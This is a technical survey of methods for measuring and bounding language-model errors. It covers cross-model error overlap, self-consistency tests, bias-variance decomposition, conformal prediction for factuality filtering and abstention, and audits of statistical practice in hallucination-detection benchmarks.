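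The method works only if models make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on just 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) reports more mixed results. A language model wrote short filters to recognise another model's recurring mistakes, such as calling a function that does not exist. For programs in the MLIR language, the filters caught 69% of the invalid outputs of the model they were built for and 24% of other models'. For summaries that leaked private details, the figures were 83% and 68%, so different models leaked in similar ways. All of these models are small. Work cited in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) suggests that errors become more alike as models grow more capable, which would make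 a second model less useful for checking a strong one.

### Feeding a model its own answers

Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed a test that needs only one model in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024). They sample an answer, insert it into the prompt as a possible answer, ask the question again and measure how far the answer probabilities shift. They expect the shift to usually be small if the model has learned the answer, and larger, toward the inserted answer, if it hasn't.

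Suppose a model gives answers A and B with probability 0.5 each. If both are correct and the model has learned this, adding A to the prompt leaves the probabilities at 0.5, and the mutual information between the first and second answers is zero. If the model hasn't learned the answer, it may repeat whichever answer is in the prompt 90% of the time. The mutual information is then ln 2 − 0.325 = 0.37 nats. The entropy of the first answer is 0.69 nats in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish several right answers from ignorance.

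The mutual information is also a lower bound on how far the model's joint distribution of answers is from the truth. The proof assumes that correct answers to repeated questions are independent. Among all distributions with independent answers, the closest to the model's is at a distance equal to the mutual information, so the true distribution is at least that far away.

A lower bound of zero does not show that the model's answer is correct, however. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, the mutual information and the semantic entropy are both zero because nothing varies. A model may also repeat an answer suggested in the prompt, even when it would have answered correctly without the suggestion. Hamidieh and colleagues report that the method improved on ordinary measures mainly for questions with several right answers, and helped little on those with only one.

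### Bias and variance over repeated attempts

If the right answer is known, researchers can separate consistent from inconsistent errors directly. Hägele and colleagues use the decomposition

error = bias² + variance

where bias is the distance between the model's average result and the target, and variance is the scatter of single attempts around that average. In classical statistics the scatter comes from retraining the model. Here it comes from repeated attempts by one fixed model.

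For coding tasks, each software test is scored 1 if the model's program passes and 0 if it fails. If programs from the model pass a test with probability p, the mean squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). A test they pass 80% of the time has an error of 0.20, with 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance. A test they never pass has an error of 1, all from bias.

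Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". For a single test, this share is p, the probability of passing. Over many equally weighted tests, it is the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt would pass if retried, so it indicates how much retrying could help.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, at least 30 attempts per question on most tasks. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, the variance share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Difficulty does not fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question had a clearly higher variance share than shorter ones, with similar accuracy. But long reasoning may result from confusion rather than cause it. A larger reasoning budget slightly lowered the variance share for every model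 except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on the general-knowledge test MMLU at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, bias made up a larger share of the remaining errors on easy questions, while on the hardest ones the variance share stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors persist as models grow. This fits the results on easy questions better, perhaps because Tan and colleagues used trivia and science questions that needed recall more than long reasoning.

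Averaging several attempts reduces only the variance. For o4-mini on science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, up to 32, and the bias did not change.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail on complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tasks all had clear targets, and they warn that bias could become the main source of error if developers train models on a badly specified objective.

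### Whether the epistemic–aleatoric split is well defined

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in contradictory ways. For example, a learner might have narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible when measured by mutual information, but close to zero under a definition that counts how many models remain plausible.

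The term "aleatoric" is no clearer, because whether an error counts as irreducible depends on which models and variables are considered. If someone fits a straight line to curved data, some error remains however much data they collect. That error is irreducible only if the model has to be a straight line. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance that remains given the recorded variables. Under this definition, the uncertainty in a dice roll is entirely aleatoric unless someone records every physical detail of the throw, in which case none of it is. With chatbots, the recorded variables can change during a conversation. For example, a user may ask when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, and the chatbot can reply by asking which country they mean.

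*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. One measures it by mutual information, and the other, found in many textbooks, defines it as the part of uncertainty that more training data would remove. A machine with two buttons illustrates the conflict. The left button shows red or blue at random, while the right button always shows the same colour, which is equally likely to be red or blue. All the training data come from the left button. The uncertainty about the right button's colour is 0.69 nats, all of it mutual information, so it is epistemic by the first definition. It is not epistemic by the second, because more presses of the left button would reveal nothing about the right button's colour, although a single press of the right button would reveal it.

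Ensembles can fail on this machine too. If training works perfectly, every member predicts a 50% chance of red for the right button. Their predictions are then identical, so the decomposition classifies all 0.69 nats as aleatoric.

Defenders of the split reply that it can be useful without being exact. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) keeps mutual information because it has worked well for choosing training examples and detecting unfamiliar inputs. *JUCAL* (2026) fixes the list of observed features first and accepts that adding a feature can change what counts as aleatoric. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves agree that the terms remain useful during training if authors define them. These replies answer the charge of vagueness but not Young's example, where the features are already fixed.

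Changing the formula does not solve the problem either. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) splits the variance of each answer's probability instead of the entropy, which avoids some mathematical objections to mutual information. But if two models lack the same information, they still agree, so the epistemic part is still zero. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Tomov and colleagues in which existing uncertainty estimators performed close to chance on questions with real aleatoric uncertainty.

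*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes starting from the decision someone has to make and defining uncertainty as the smallest loss that person can expect given their current beliefs. This is the variance under squared error and the entropy under the logarithmic score. The reducible part is how much particular new data should lower that loss on average. For the two-button machine under the logarithmic score, another thousand left presses would not lower the expected loss, while one right press would lower it by 0.69 nats.

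## Guaranteed error limits from conformal prediction

Detector scores rank answers by how doubtful they are, but a developer who needs to keep failures to at most 10% of new cases cannot choose a cutoff from the ranking alone. Conformal prediction chooses the cutoff using a fairly small set of labelled cases and gives a proven limit on the failure rate. The limit holds for any model and any score, although a poor score makes the output less useful.

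### The threshold and the proof

The usual version, split conformal prediction, sets aside n labelled cases that played no part in building the model or the score. These form the calibration set. For a model that answers four-option questions, the steps are:

1. Give each calibration question a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it assigned to the right option.
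2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Here α is the tolerated failure rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new question, score each option in the same way and output every option whose score is at most the threshold.

The system outputs a set of options that contains the right one with probability at least 1−α. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. The set may contain one option when the model is confident and all four when it is not.

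The proof needs only exchangeability, the assumption that past and new cases could be reordered without changing their joint probability. If there are no ties, the score of the new question's right option is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the 99 calibration scores. The output contains the right option exactly when this score is no higher than the 90th-lowest calibration score, meaning its rank is 90 or lower. The probability that the output contains the right option is therefore 90/100. In general it is k/(n+1), which lies between 1−α and 1−α + 1/(n+1).

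A small calibration set cannot support a strict error limit. With n = 50 and α = 0.01, k is 51, but the set has only 50 scores. The system must then output every option, which satisfies the guarantee but doesn't help the user choose among them.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new questions. With a set of 99 cases, the true success rate typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and a developer who draws an unlucky set may run a system that succeeds only 85% of the time. Using 999 cases reduces the typical difference to about 1 point.

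### Removing doubtful claims

Open-ended questions have too many possible answers to list. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, keep a single answer and make it less specific. "Born in Kentucky" is compatible with more birthplaces than "born in Hodgenville, Kentucky", so deleting a detail has the same effect as adding answers to a prediction set.

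In their method, a language model splits each calibration answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score, and people mark the claims true or false. Each answer's score is the highest confidence given to any of its false claims, because a cutoff at that level removes all of them. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible score. The k-th smallest of these answer scores becomes the threshold, and a new answer keeps only the claims that score above it. By the same rank argument, the remaining claims are all true with probability at least 1−α.

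Suppose 99 calibration answers give a threshold of 0.65 at α = 0.1, and a new biography of an invented chemist contains five claims.

| Claim | Confidence | True? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| She was born in Sweden | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| She taught at Uppsala | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| She won a national prize in 1962 | 0.60 | No | No |
| She had two sons | 0.40 | Yes | No |

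Every claim left in the filtered biography is true, but filtering also removed the true claim about her sons. At α = 0.2, the threshold is the 80th smallest score. If that score is 0.55, the false claim about the prize stays in. At α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, filtering also removes the claim about her job at Uppsala.

Under this guarantee, an answer counts as a failure if it contains even one false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a weaker guarantee, that at least a chosen share of the remaining claims is true, but it kept little additional text.

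### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 on 50 prompts from each of three collections and checked every claim by hand. They scored each claim by counting how many of five other sampled answers contained it.

| Task | Answers wholly true before filtering | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Search questions | about 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
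| Mathematics | about 75% | about 90% | about 10% |

Filtering can remove a much larger share of claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B. At a target of 80%, it removed more than 80% of all claims, including about 80% of the correct ones, and left four or five claims per answer. Mistral's answers contained roughly 20 claims, of which about a fifth were false. To make such an answer wholly true, the filter must remove all of its roughly four false claims, but the scores separated true claims from false ones only moderately well.

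An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. A system that returns nothing 40% of the time meets a 90% target even if one in six of its other answers contains a falsehood. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore also measured how many outputs kept at least one claim and what share of those were entirely true. Strict targets produced many empty outputs, even though the models were given reference texts containing the needed information. Larger scoring models did not reliably help. A small entailment model checked claims against the reference text at least as well as much larger language models did.

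The same method can also limit how much a summary leaves out. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) scores each sentence of a document for importance and sets the threshold low enough that the summary keeps all the important sentences with probability 1−α. This guarantee of completeness depends on what the people who labelled the calibration documents considered important.

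### Averages that hide a weak group

A guarantee of 90% success on average allows a much lower success rate on some kinds of question. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and the system succeeds on 97% of them, but on only 62% of the hard ones. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.90. Someone who asks only hard questions faces a failure rate of 38%, nearly four times the 10% limit.

Rubashevskii and colleagues found such gaps when they calibrated one threshold on eight topics together. With Gemma and a target of 80%, the rate averaged 80% across topics but was 88% for films and 65% for artworks.

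If each question's topic is known, a system can calibrate a separate threshold for each topic, provided each has enough labelled cases. Rubashevskii and colleagues' own method does not need the topic. It uses one part of the calibration data to train a small network to predict, from the prompt, how high a threshold would be safe. It then divides each claim's uncertainty by that prediction and calibrates a single threshold for these ratios on the rest of the data. If the predictions for two prompts are 0.2 and 0.4, a claim with uncertainty 0.3 has a ratio of 1.5 for the first and 0.75 for the second, so a shared threshold of 1 removes the claim only from the first answer.

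This brought all eight topics to between 78% and 81% while removing about as many claims overall as the single threshold did. The results varied more across random splits of the data. The proof still covers only the average, so the improvement for each topic is an experimental finding that may not hold for other topics.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee, in which the success rate holds for groups of prompts defined by features chosen in advance, such as the topic or an estimate of difficulty. No method can guarantee the rate for every individual prompt without further assumptions, since the calibration data may contain nothing like that prompt. The paper's method samples many answers and returns a set meant to include at least one correct answer, with a looser threshold for harder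 prompts. The user still has to work out which answer in the set is correct.

A second version of their method lowers α by a safety margin proportional to 1/√n. With high probability, the promised rate then holds for the particular calibration set the developer drew. As stated, this second theorem also concerns the average over all prompts.

### Claims that depend on each other

Deleting claims one at a time can ruin a proof. In the standard proof that √2 is irrational, the step "p² is even" follows from "p² = 2q²". If the filter removes "p² = 2q²" and keeps "p² is even", the reader gets a conclusion without its premise.

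*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) uses a graph that links each claim to the earlier claims it relies on. A claim stays only if it and all its premises pass the threshold, and calibration uses the same rule. One doubtful early step can therefore remove most of a solution. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that the method loses up to 60% of true claims when α is below 0.1.

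Hittesdorf and colleagues reduce the loss of true claims by learning a better score. They replace the yes-or-no steps of the procedure with smooth approximations, so that training can adjust the score to keep more true claims. They then use the learned score in the original procedure, which preserves the guarantee. In the best cases, the method kept 141% more true claims on mathematics problems and 61% more on a mixed reasoning test, though the mathematics set had only 202 problems.

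Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, sample complete answers and do not edit them. They multiply the confidence scores of the claims in each answer and draw the final answer only from answers whose product reaches a threshold τ. For example, an answer with three claims scored 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 has a product of 0.77, so it qualifies at τ = 0.7. The allowed answers keep their relative probabilities under the model, and abstaining is always allowed, with a starting weight of 0.1.

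If 4 of 20 sampled answers qualify, their combined weight is 0.9 × 4/20 = 0.18, and the system abstains with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.18), or about 36%. If all 20 qualify, it abstains 10% of the time, and if none do, it always abstains.

Raising τ can increase the risk for a particular prompt by excluding a right answer while a wrong one with a higher score remains. The proof requires a risk that never increases as τ rises, so for each calibration prompt Emmenegger and colleagues use the highest risk found at τ or any higher value.

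In tests with Llama 3.3 70B on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, both the sampling method and claim removal met the targets. On mathematics, claim removal left very many solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%. With the sampling method, the solutions the system did give became more complete as the target rose.

For biographies, answers from the sampling method lost less detail, but the model that judged usefulness rated a heavily cut biography above an abstention, so claim removal scored higher overall. The biographies that the sampling method gave were also slightly less likely to be wholly true. GPT-5.4 supplied the labels in these experiments, so the guarantee covers errors that GPT-5.4 detects. The guarantee is exact only for draws from a finite batch, such as the 20 sampled answers, and approximate for other ways of sampling.

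### Conformal abstention

A system that gives short answers can only answer or abstain. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, answer a question when the model's confidence reaches a cutoff, and choose the lowest cutoff that satisfies

(wrong answers given on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the system may give at most nine wrong answers on the calibration set. If the cutoff were chosen using all 100 cases, including the new one, it would allow at most ten wrong answers. The new case is equally likely to be any of the 100, so the system would answer it wrongly with probability at most 10%. In practice, whether the model is wrong on the new case is unknown, so the rule adds 1 to the calibration count as if it were. This can only make the cutoff stricter, and a stricter cutoff never adds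 wrong answers, so the 10% limit still holds.

The rule limits the probability, over all questions, including those the system declines to answer, that it gives a wrong answer. The error rate among the answers it gives can be far higher.

| Answered, out of 100 questions | Wrong answers | Share of all questions | Share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9 | 9% | 10% |
| 30 | 9 | 9% | 30% |
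| 12 | 9 | 9% | 75% |

All three systems meet the 10% limit. The last column, the error rate among answers given, matters more to someone reading an answer, but the proof does not cover it because a stricter cutoff can raise that rate. In the earlier example of ten ranked answers, giving four answers instead of six raised it from 17% to 25%.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to derive a lower limit on the share of answers that are right when the model doesn't abstain. One step treats the model's accuracy on the calibration set as its true accuracy. With 100 calibration questions, the standard error of that accuracy can be up to 5 percentage points, so the limit is an estimate and lacks the certainty of the rank argument. In the paper's experiments on six datasets, 75% of the answers given were right on average.

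Another approach, which *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes, is to rewrite the condition without a division:

P(answers and is wrong) − α × P(answers) ≤ 0

In the table, the first system gives 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.90 = 0 and passes, while the second gives 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.06 and fails.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead computes an upper confidence limit on the error rate among the answers a system gives. Suppose a system with a fixed cutoff answers 200 labelled questions and gets 8 wrong. Its observed error rate is 4%, and the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method gives a 95% upper limit of about 7%, so the system meets a 10% target but not a 5% one.

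Error limits that hold with high probability for a particular calibration set require more data than limits that hold on average. With 1,000 calibration questions, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' basic rule adds about 0.1 percentage points to the observed error rate. A simple limit that holds with 95% probability adds 3.9 points (√(ln(1/0.05)/2,000)), though methods designed for right-or-wrong outcomes usually give tighter limits.

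*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies another quantity to limit, the expected share of errors in a batch of accepted answers. A single batch can still exceed the limit.

The model still has to abstain on some questions, whichever target is chosen. If it errs on 40% of questions and may give wrong answers on only 10% of all questions, it must abstain on at least 30%, even if its confidence score perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a lower limit on the abstention rate that holds for any distribution of questions.

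### When the questions change

Exchangeability fails when users begin to ask different questions. If the share of hard questions in the earlier example rises from 20% to 50%, the success rate falls from 90% to 79.5%, and nothing in the system's output reveals the change.

Chen and colleagues filtered answers from Qwen3-4B with a threshold calibrated on GPT-4's answers. The share of wholly true outputs fell below the target, especially at strict levels, and the drop on mathematics was large. Some entailment-based scores still met the target, but they removed many more true claims and did not meet it consistently with other models. A model update can therefore invalidate a threshold even if users' questions stay the same.

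They then replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of wholly true outputs fell sharply as the proportion of replacements rose. When a quarter of the claims had been replaced, adding false claims to the calibration data at the same rate restored the guarantee but left many more outputs empty. Adding them at only 10% left the results far below the target.

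If a developer knows how the mix of questions has changed, reweighting the calibration cases can restore the guarantee. In the example, each hard case would get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each easy one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the threshold would be a weighted quantile. Rubashevskii and colleagues cite a 2026 method that sets the weights by how similar each calibration prompt is to the new one. As with importance sampling, the calibration data must include the kinds of question that have become common.

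### Wrong labels and reused data

Random labelling mistakes usually make the system too cautious. *SCOPE* (2026), which uses language models to choose the better of two answers, flipped up to 20% of the calibration labels at random. The true error rate among accepted judgments stayed below the 10% target and fell as the noise increased, but at 20% noise many of the systems accepted almost nothing. *IntroConformal* (2026) found the same pattern for a model that describes images, where 15% noise lowered the risk from 5.4% to below 0.1%. Most outputs that pass a strict filter are right, so random flips create more apparent errors than they hide.

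Systematic labelling mistakes are more dangerous. If the labellers share a misconception with the model and miss half of its errors, a 10% limit on the errors they catch allows a true error rate of about 20%. *IntroConformal* acknowledges that its experiment does not cover this case.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also calibrate the automatic grader to limit the effect of its mistakes. For a dataset with long answers, they checked 100 graded answers by hand and set the grader's cutoff so that it accepted only four wrong ones. By the same add-one rule, the expected true error rate is then at most (4 + 1)/101, or about 5 percentage points, above the measured rate.

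For classifiers whose labels are replaced at random at a known rate ε, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) corrects the threshold directly. The share of noisy labels that fall inside the output sets is a mixture of the shares for clean labels and for random ones, so

clean share = (noisy share − ε × random share) / (1 − ε)

If ε is 0.1 and a threshold covers 86% of the noisy labels and 50% of random ones, it covers (0.86 − 0.05)/0.9 = 90% of the clean labels. Ignoring the noise would have made the threshold looser and the sets larger than necessary.

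Using the calibration data to choose the score also breaks the guarantee. Suppose a developer tries 20 scoring prompts on the same 100 questions and keeps the one with the fewest errors. If all 20 have a true error rate of 10% and their errors are independent, the best will typically show an error rate of about 5% on those questions. The rank argument no longer applies, because the developer chose the score for doing well on these questions.

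The simplest repair is to split the data. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) sets two cutoffs, one for whether a question seems answerable and one for confidence in the answer. It chooses both on one set of questions, freezes them, and computes the error limits on a second set. Because it certifies two error rates, it allows each limit a 5% chance of failure, for a total of 10%. A developer who does not want to split the data can instead correct for the number of settings tried. For 20 settings and an overall failure chance of 5%, each limit must hold with probability 99.75%, which requires a wider safety margin.

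## How rigorously reliability research uses statistics

Most of the statistical methods this field needs are decades old, but researchers often don't use them. Several teams have audited papers, benchmarks and company reports to find out how often these methods are missing. Others have repeated well-known tests of hallucination detectors and found that much of the detectors' apparent performance came from how researchers labelled the answers or wrote the prompts.

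### Audits of papers and company reports

A small test will usually miss a small but real improvement. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) studied GLUE, a set of language tests that was a standard benchmark before chatbots. For each test, they estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that an experiment would detect 80% of the time, and compared it with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record.

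| Test | Questions | Smallest detectable improvement (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Most of the papers reported no significance test. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power, and that about half would have been significant.

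Significant improvements found with small tests are also exaggerated on average. Suppose a new model is truly 1 point better and the standard error of the difference is also 1 point. The result is significant only if the observed gain is at least 1.96 points, which happens about 17% of the time. These gains average about 2.5 points, so someone who reads only the significant results will think the improvement is two and a half times its real size.

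The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as proof of no difference. On 200 questions like those in the earlier comparison of models A and B, a test would miss a real 3-point loss about 60% of the time. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines 17 published claims that shrinking a model does not reduce accuracy, and checks whether each test was large enough to detect the loss that was ruled out. It finds that the sources have no standard for reporting this.

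*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest count for newer work. In it, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 17.1% chose any of their questions at random, although the usual margin of error assumes random draws. These percentages are approximate, because agreement was only moderate on the 46 papers that two experts reviewed.

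Audits from 2026 cover narrower fields. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* found that 21 of 28 sets of results from tests of AI hiring tools had no measure of variability. *Typed Decision Models* found that 12 of 27 papers testing a new class of model gave neither intervals nor significance tests for their main results. These samples are too small and too different from Bean and colleagues' to show whether practice has improved.

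Missing test details can be as serious as missing intervals. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations, the published results omitted at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, all the scores came from a single organisation. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The 5% threshold ignores sample size, so chance may explain some of these differences.

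Companies' own reports have similar gaps. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 12 model developers and could directly verify only 21% from published information. Because the sample is small, the Wilson interval is wide, from 13% to 33%. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 38.1% of 412 claims as well supported, but only 26.3% of the safety claims. Reporting can differ even for the same test. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals for a virology test, while the reports on Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 did not. However, Google's report left out the human scores needed for comparison.

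### How word overlap inflated detector scores

To test a hallucination detector, researchers need to know which of a model's answers are wrong. Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many researchers have used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap designed to evaluate summaries. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined how this choice affects detectors' measured performance.

The usual version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. If the series has c words, the answer m words and the reference r words, then

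ROUGE-L = 2c / (m + r)

A common rule is to label an answer wrong if its word-overlap score against the reference is below 0.3. Suppose the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". A correct 12-word sentence ending in "1813" shares one word with the reference and scores 2/13, or 0.15, so the rule labels it wrong. With a one-word reference, the rule rejects every answer longer than five words. The rule also accepts some false answers. If the reference is "24 episodes", the answer "23 episodes" scores 2/4, or 0.5.

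The researchers had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B answer about 11,600 questions from three collections. They labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, and once with GPT-4o-mini, which checked whether the answer meant the same as the reference. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% under ROUGE-L and 39.0% under GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how well several detectors seemed to work on these answers.

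| Detector | AUROC with word-overlap labels | AUROC with the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Effective rank (spread of internal activations) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy ranks last in the table with word-overlap labels but first with the judge's labels. The best detector with word-overlap labels only measures answer length.

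The paper reports a 45.9% fall in perplexity's AUROC, but that is the fall divided by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the fall is 31%. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

This was the worst case for perplexity. Llama's average scores for perplexity and semantic entropy across the three collections were about the same with either set of labels. Adding five example questions with short answers to the prompt also narrowed most of the gaps for both models, because their answers then looked more like the references.

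### Why two bad measurements can agree

A detector can appear accurate if its errors match those in the labels. Suppose a model gives 100 long answers and 100 short ones, and half of each group are correct. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so a detector that flags long answers has a true AUROC of 0.5.

If the labelling rule marks every long answer wrong but labels the short ones correctly, the "wrong" group contains 100 long answers and 50 short ones, and the "right" group contains 50 short ones. Two thirds of the pairs match a long "wrong" answer with a short "right" one, and the detector ranks these as the labels do. The other third are ties, which count as half. The measured AUROC is therefore 2/3 + 1/6, or 0.83, even though the detector's scores are unrelated to whether an answer is true.

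More complex detectors can benefit in the same way if their scores depend on length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. The researchers also repeated sentences within Mistral's answers. This added no information, but after four repetitions the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964. But length does not explain every result. Perplexity correlated strongly with length for Llama (0.84), yet its average AUROC hardly changed with the new labels.

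Answer length is also somewhat informative, because false answers tended to be longer. When the judge labelled the answers and the prompt included example questions, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.69 for EigenScore and 0.73 for semantic entropy. For Llama, the variation in length reached 0.75 and semantic entropy 0.77. Length performed about as well as several complex methods, but semantic entropy was slightly better on average.

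These conclusions depend on the judge being more accurate than word overlap. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, and both methods caught 96% of the errors the people found. But the people agreed with only 40% of the answers word overlap marked wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. The researchers chose these answers to examine disagreements between the two methods, so the figures do not describe typical answers.

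The judge's mistakes may have lowered the new scores somewhat. If half the answers are correct and a grader mislabels a random 15% of both the correct and the incorrect ones, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 appears to have 0.78. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also found that random labelling mistakes make detectors look worse than they are, whereas mistakes that depend on the answer had different effects. A detector that shares the grader's mistakes can look better than it is.

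*The Illusion of Progress* tested only two small models and mostly reported single runs. It does not overturn the average AUROC of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy, because their labels came from GPT-4.

### Tests that measure something else

A test with accurate labels can still fail to measure hallucination detection. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets, using up to 12 models. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a false one. On one of these, HaluEval, simply comparing word frequencies with the reference answer gave an AUROC of 0.98. A probe could therefore score well by recognising wording, which may have happened in Aiersilan's tests on HaluEval.

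In the other two collections, HaluBench and RAGTruth, the models had written their answers freely. On HaluBench, two trained probes reached about 0.91, while methods trained without labels were near chance. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stay faithful to a supplied text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

The RAGTruth result is also uncertain, because the researchers tested on only 100 of the 500 answers. With about 31 answers in one class and 69 in the other, the standard error of an AUROC near chance is about 0.06. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.60 could easily score 0.55, so the result is better evidence against strong detectors than against weak ones.

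Some tests also count admissions of uncertainty as hallucinations. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own paper had done so.

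When a test counts refusals as hallucinations, a detector can raise its score by flagging refusals. Suppose a third of the responses counted as hallucinations are "I don't know". A program that flags only this phrase would have an AUROC of 0.67 without detecting any false statements. *The Illusion of Progress* also counts refusals as hallucinations. When Llama answered questions from SQuAD, one of the three collections, with examples in the prompt, 924 of the roughly 3,390 responses counted as hallucinations were refusals.

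Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. They distinguished admissions of uncertainty, errors that some rephrasing corrects, and errors that no rephrasing corrects. When they also tested prompts that invited the model to say "I don't know", seven uncertainty-based detectors gave admissions of uncertainty an average suspicion score of 0.57, compared with 0.42 for each kind of error. The detectors missed half of the errors that no rephrasing corrected. The seven methods differed widely, so these averages don't show that every detector behaves this way.

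*Mycelium* (2026) adds that benchmarks differ in where their answers come from, which errors they count, and whether they label whole answers or short passages. An AUROC of 0.80 on one benchmark is therefore not necessarily better than 0.70 on another.

### Leaks, selection and luck

Researchers can inflate a score by using test results to improve the system they are testing. In at least seven of the papers in the *Typed Decision Models* audit, researchers changed the design, metric or threshold after an evaluation. In one, a series of changes to the input raised the correlation with video-quality ratings from 0.576 to 0.797. Some of that gain may be real, but measuring how much would require fresh data.

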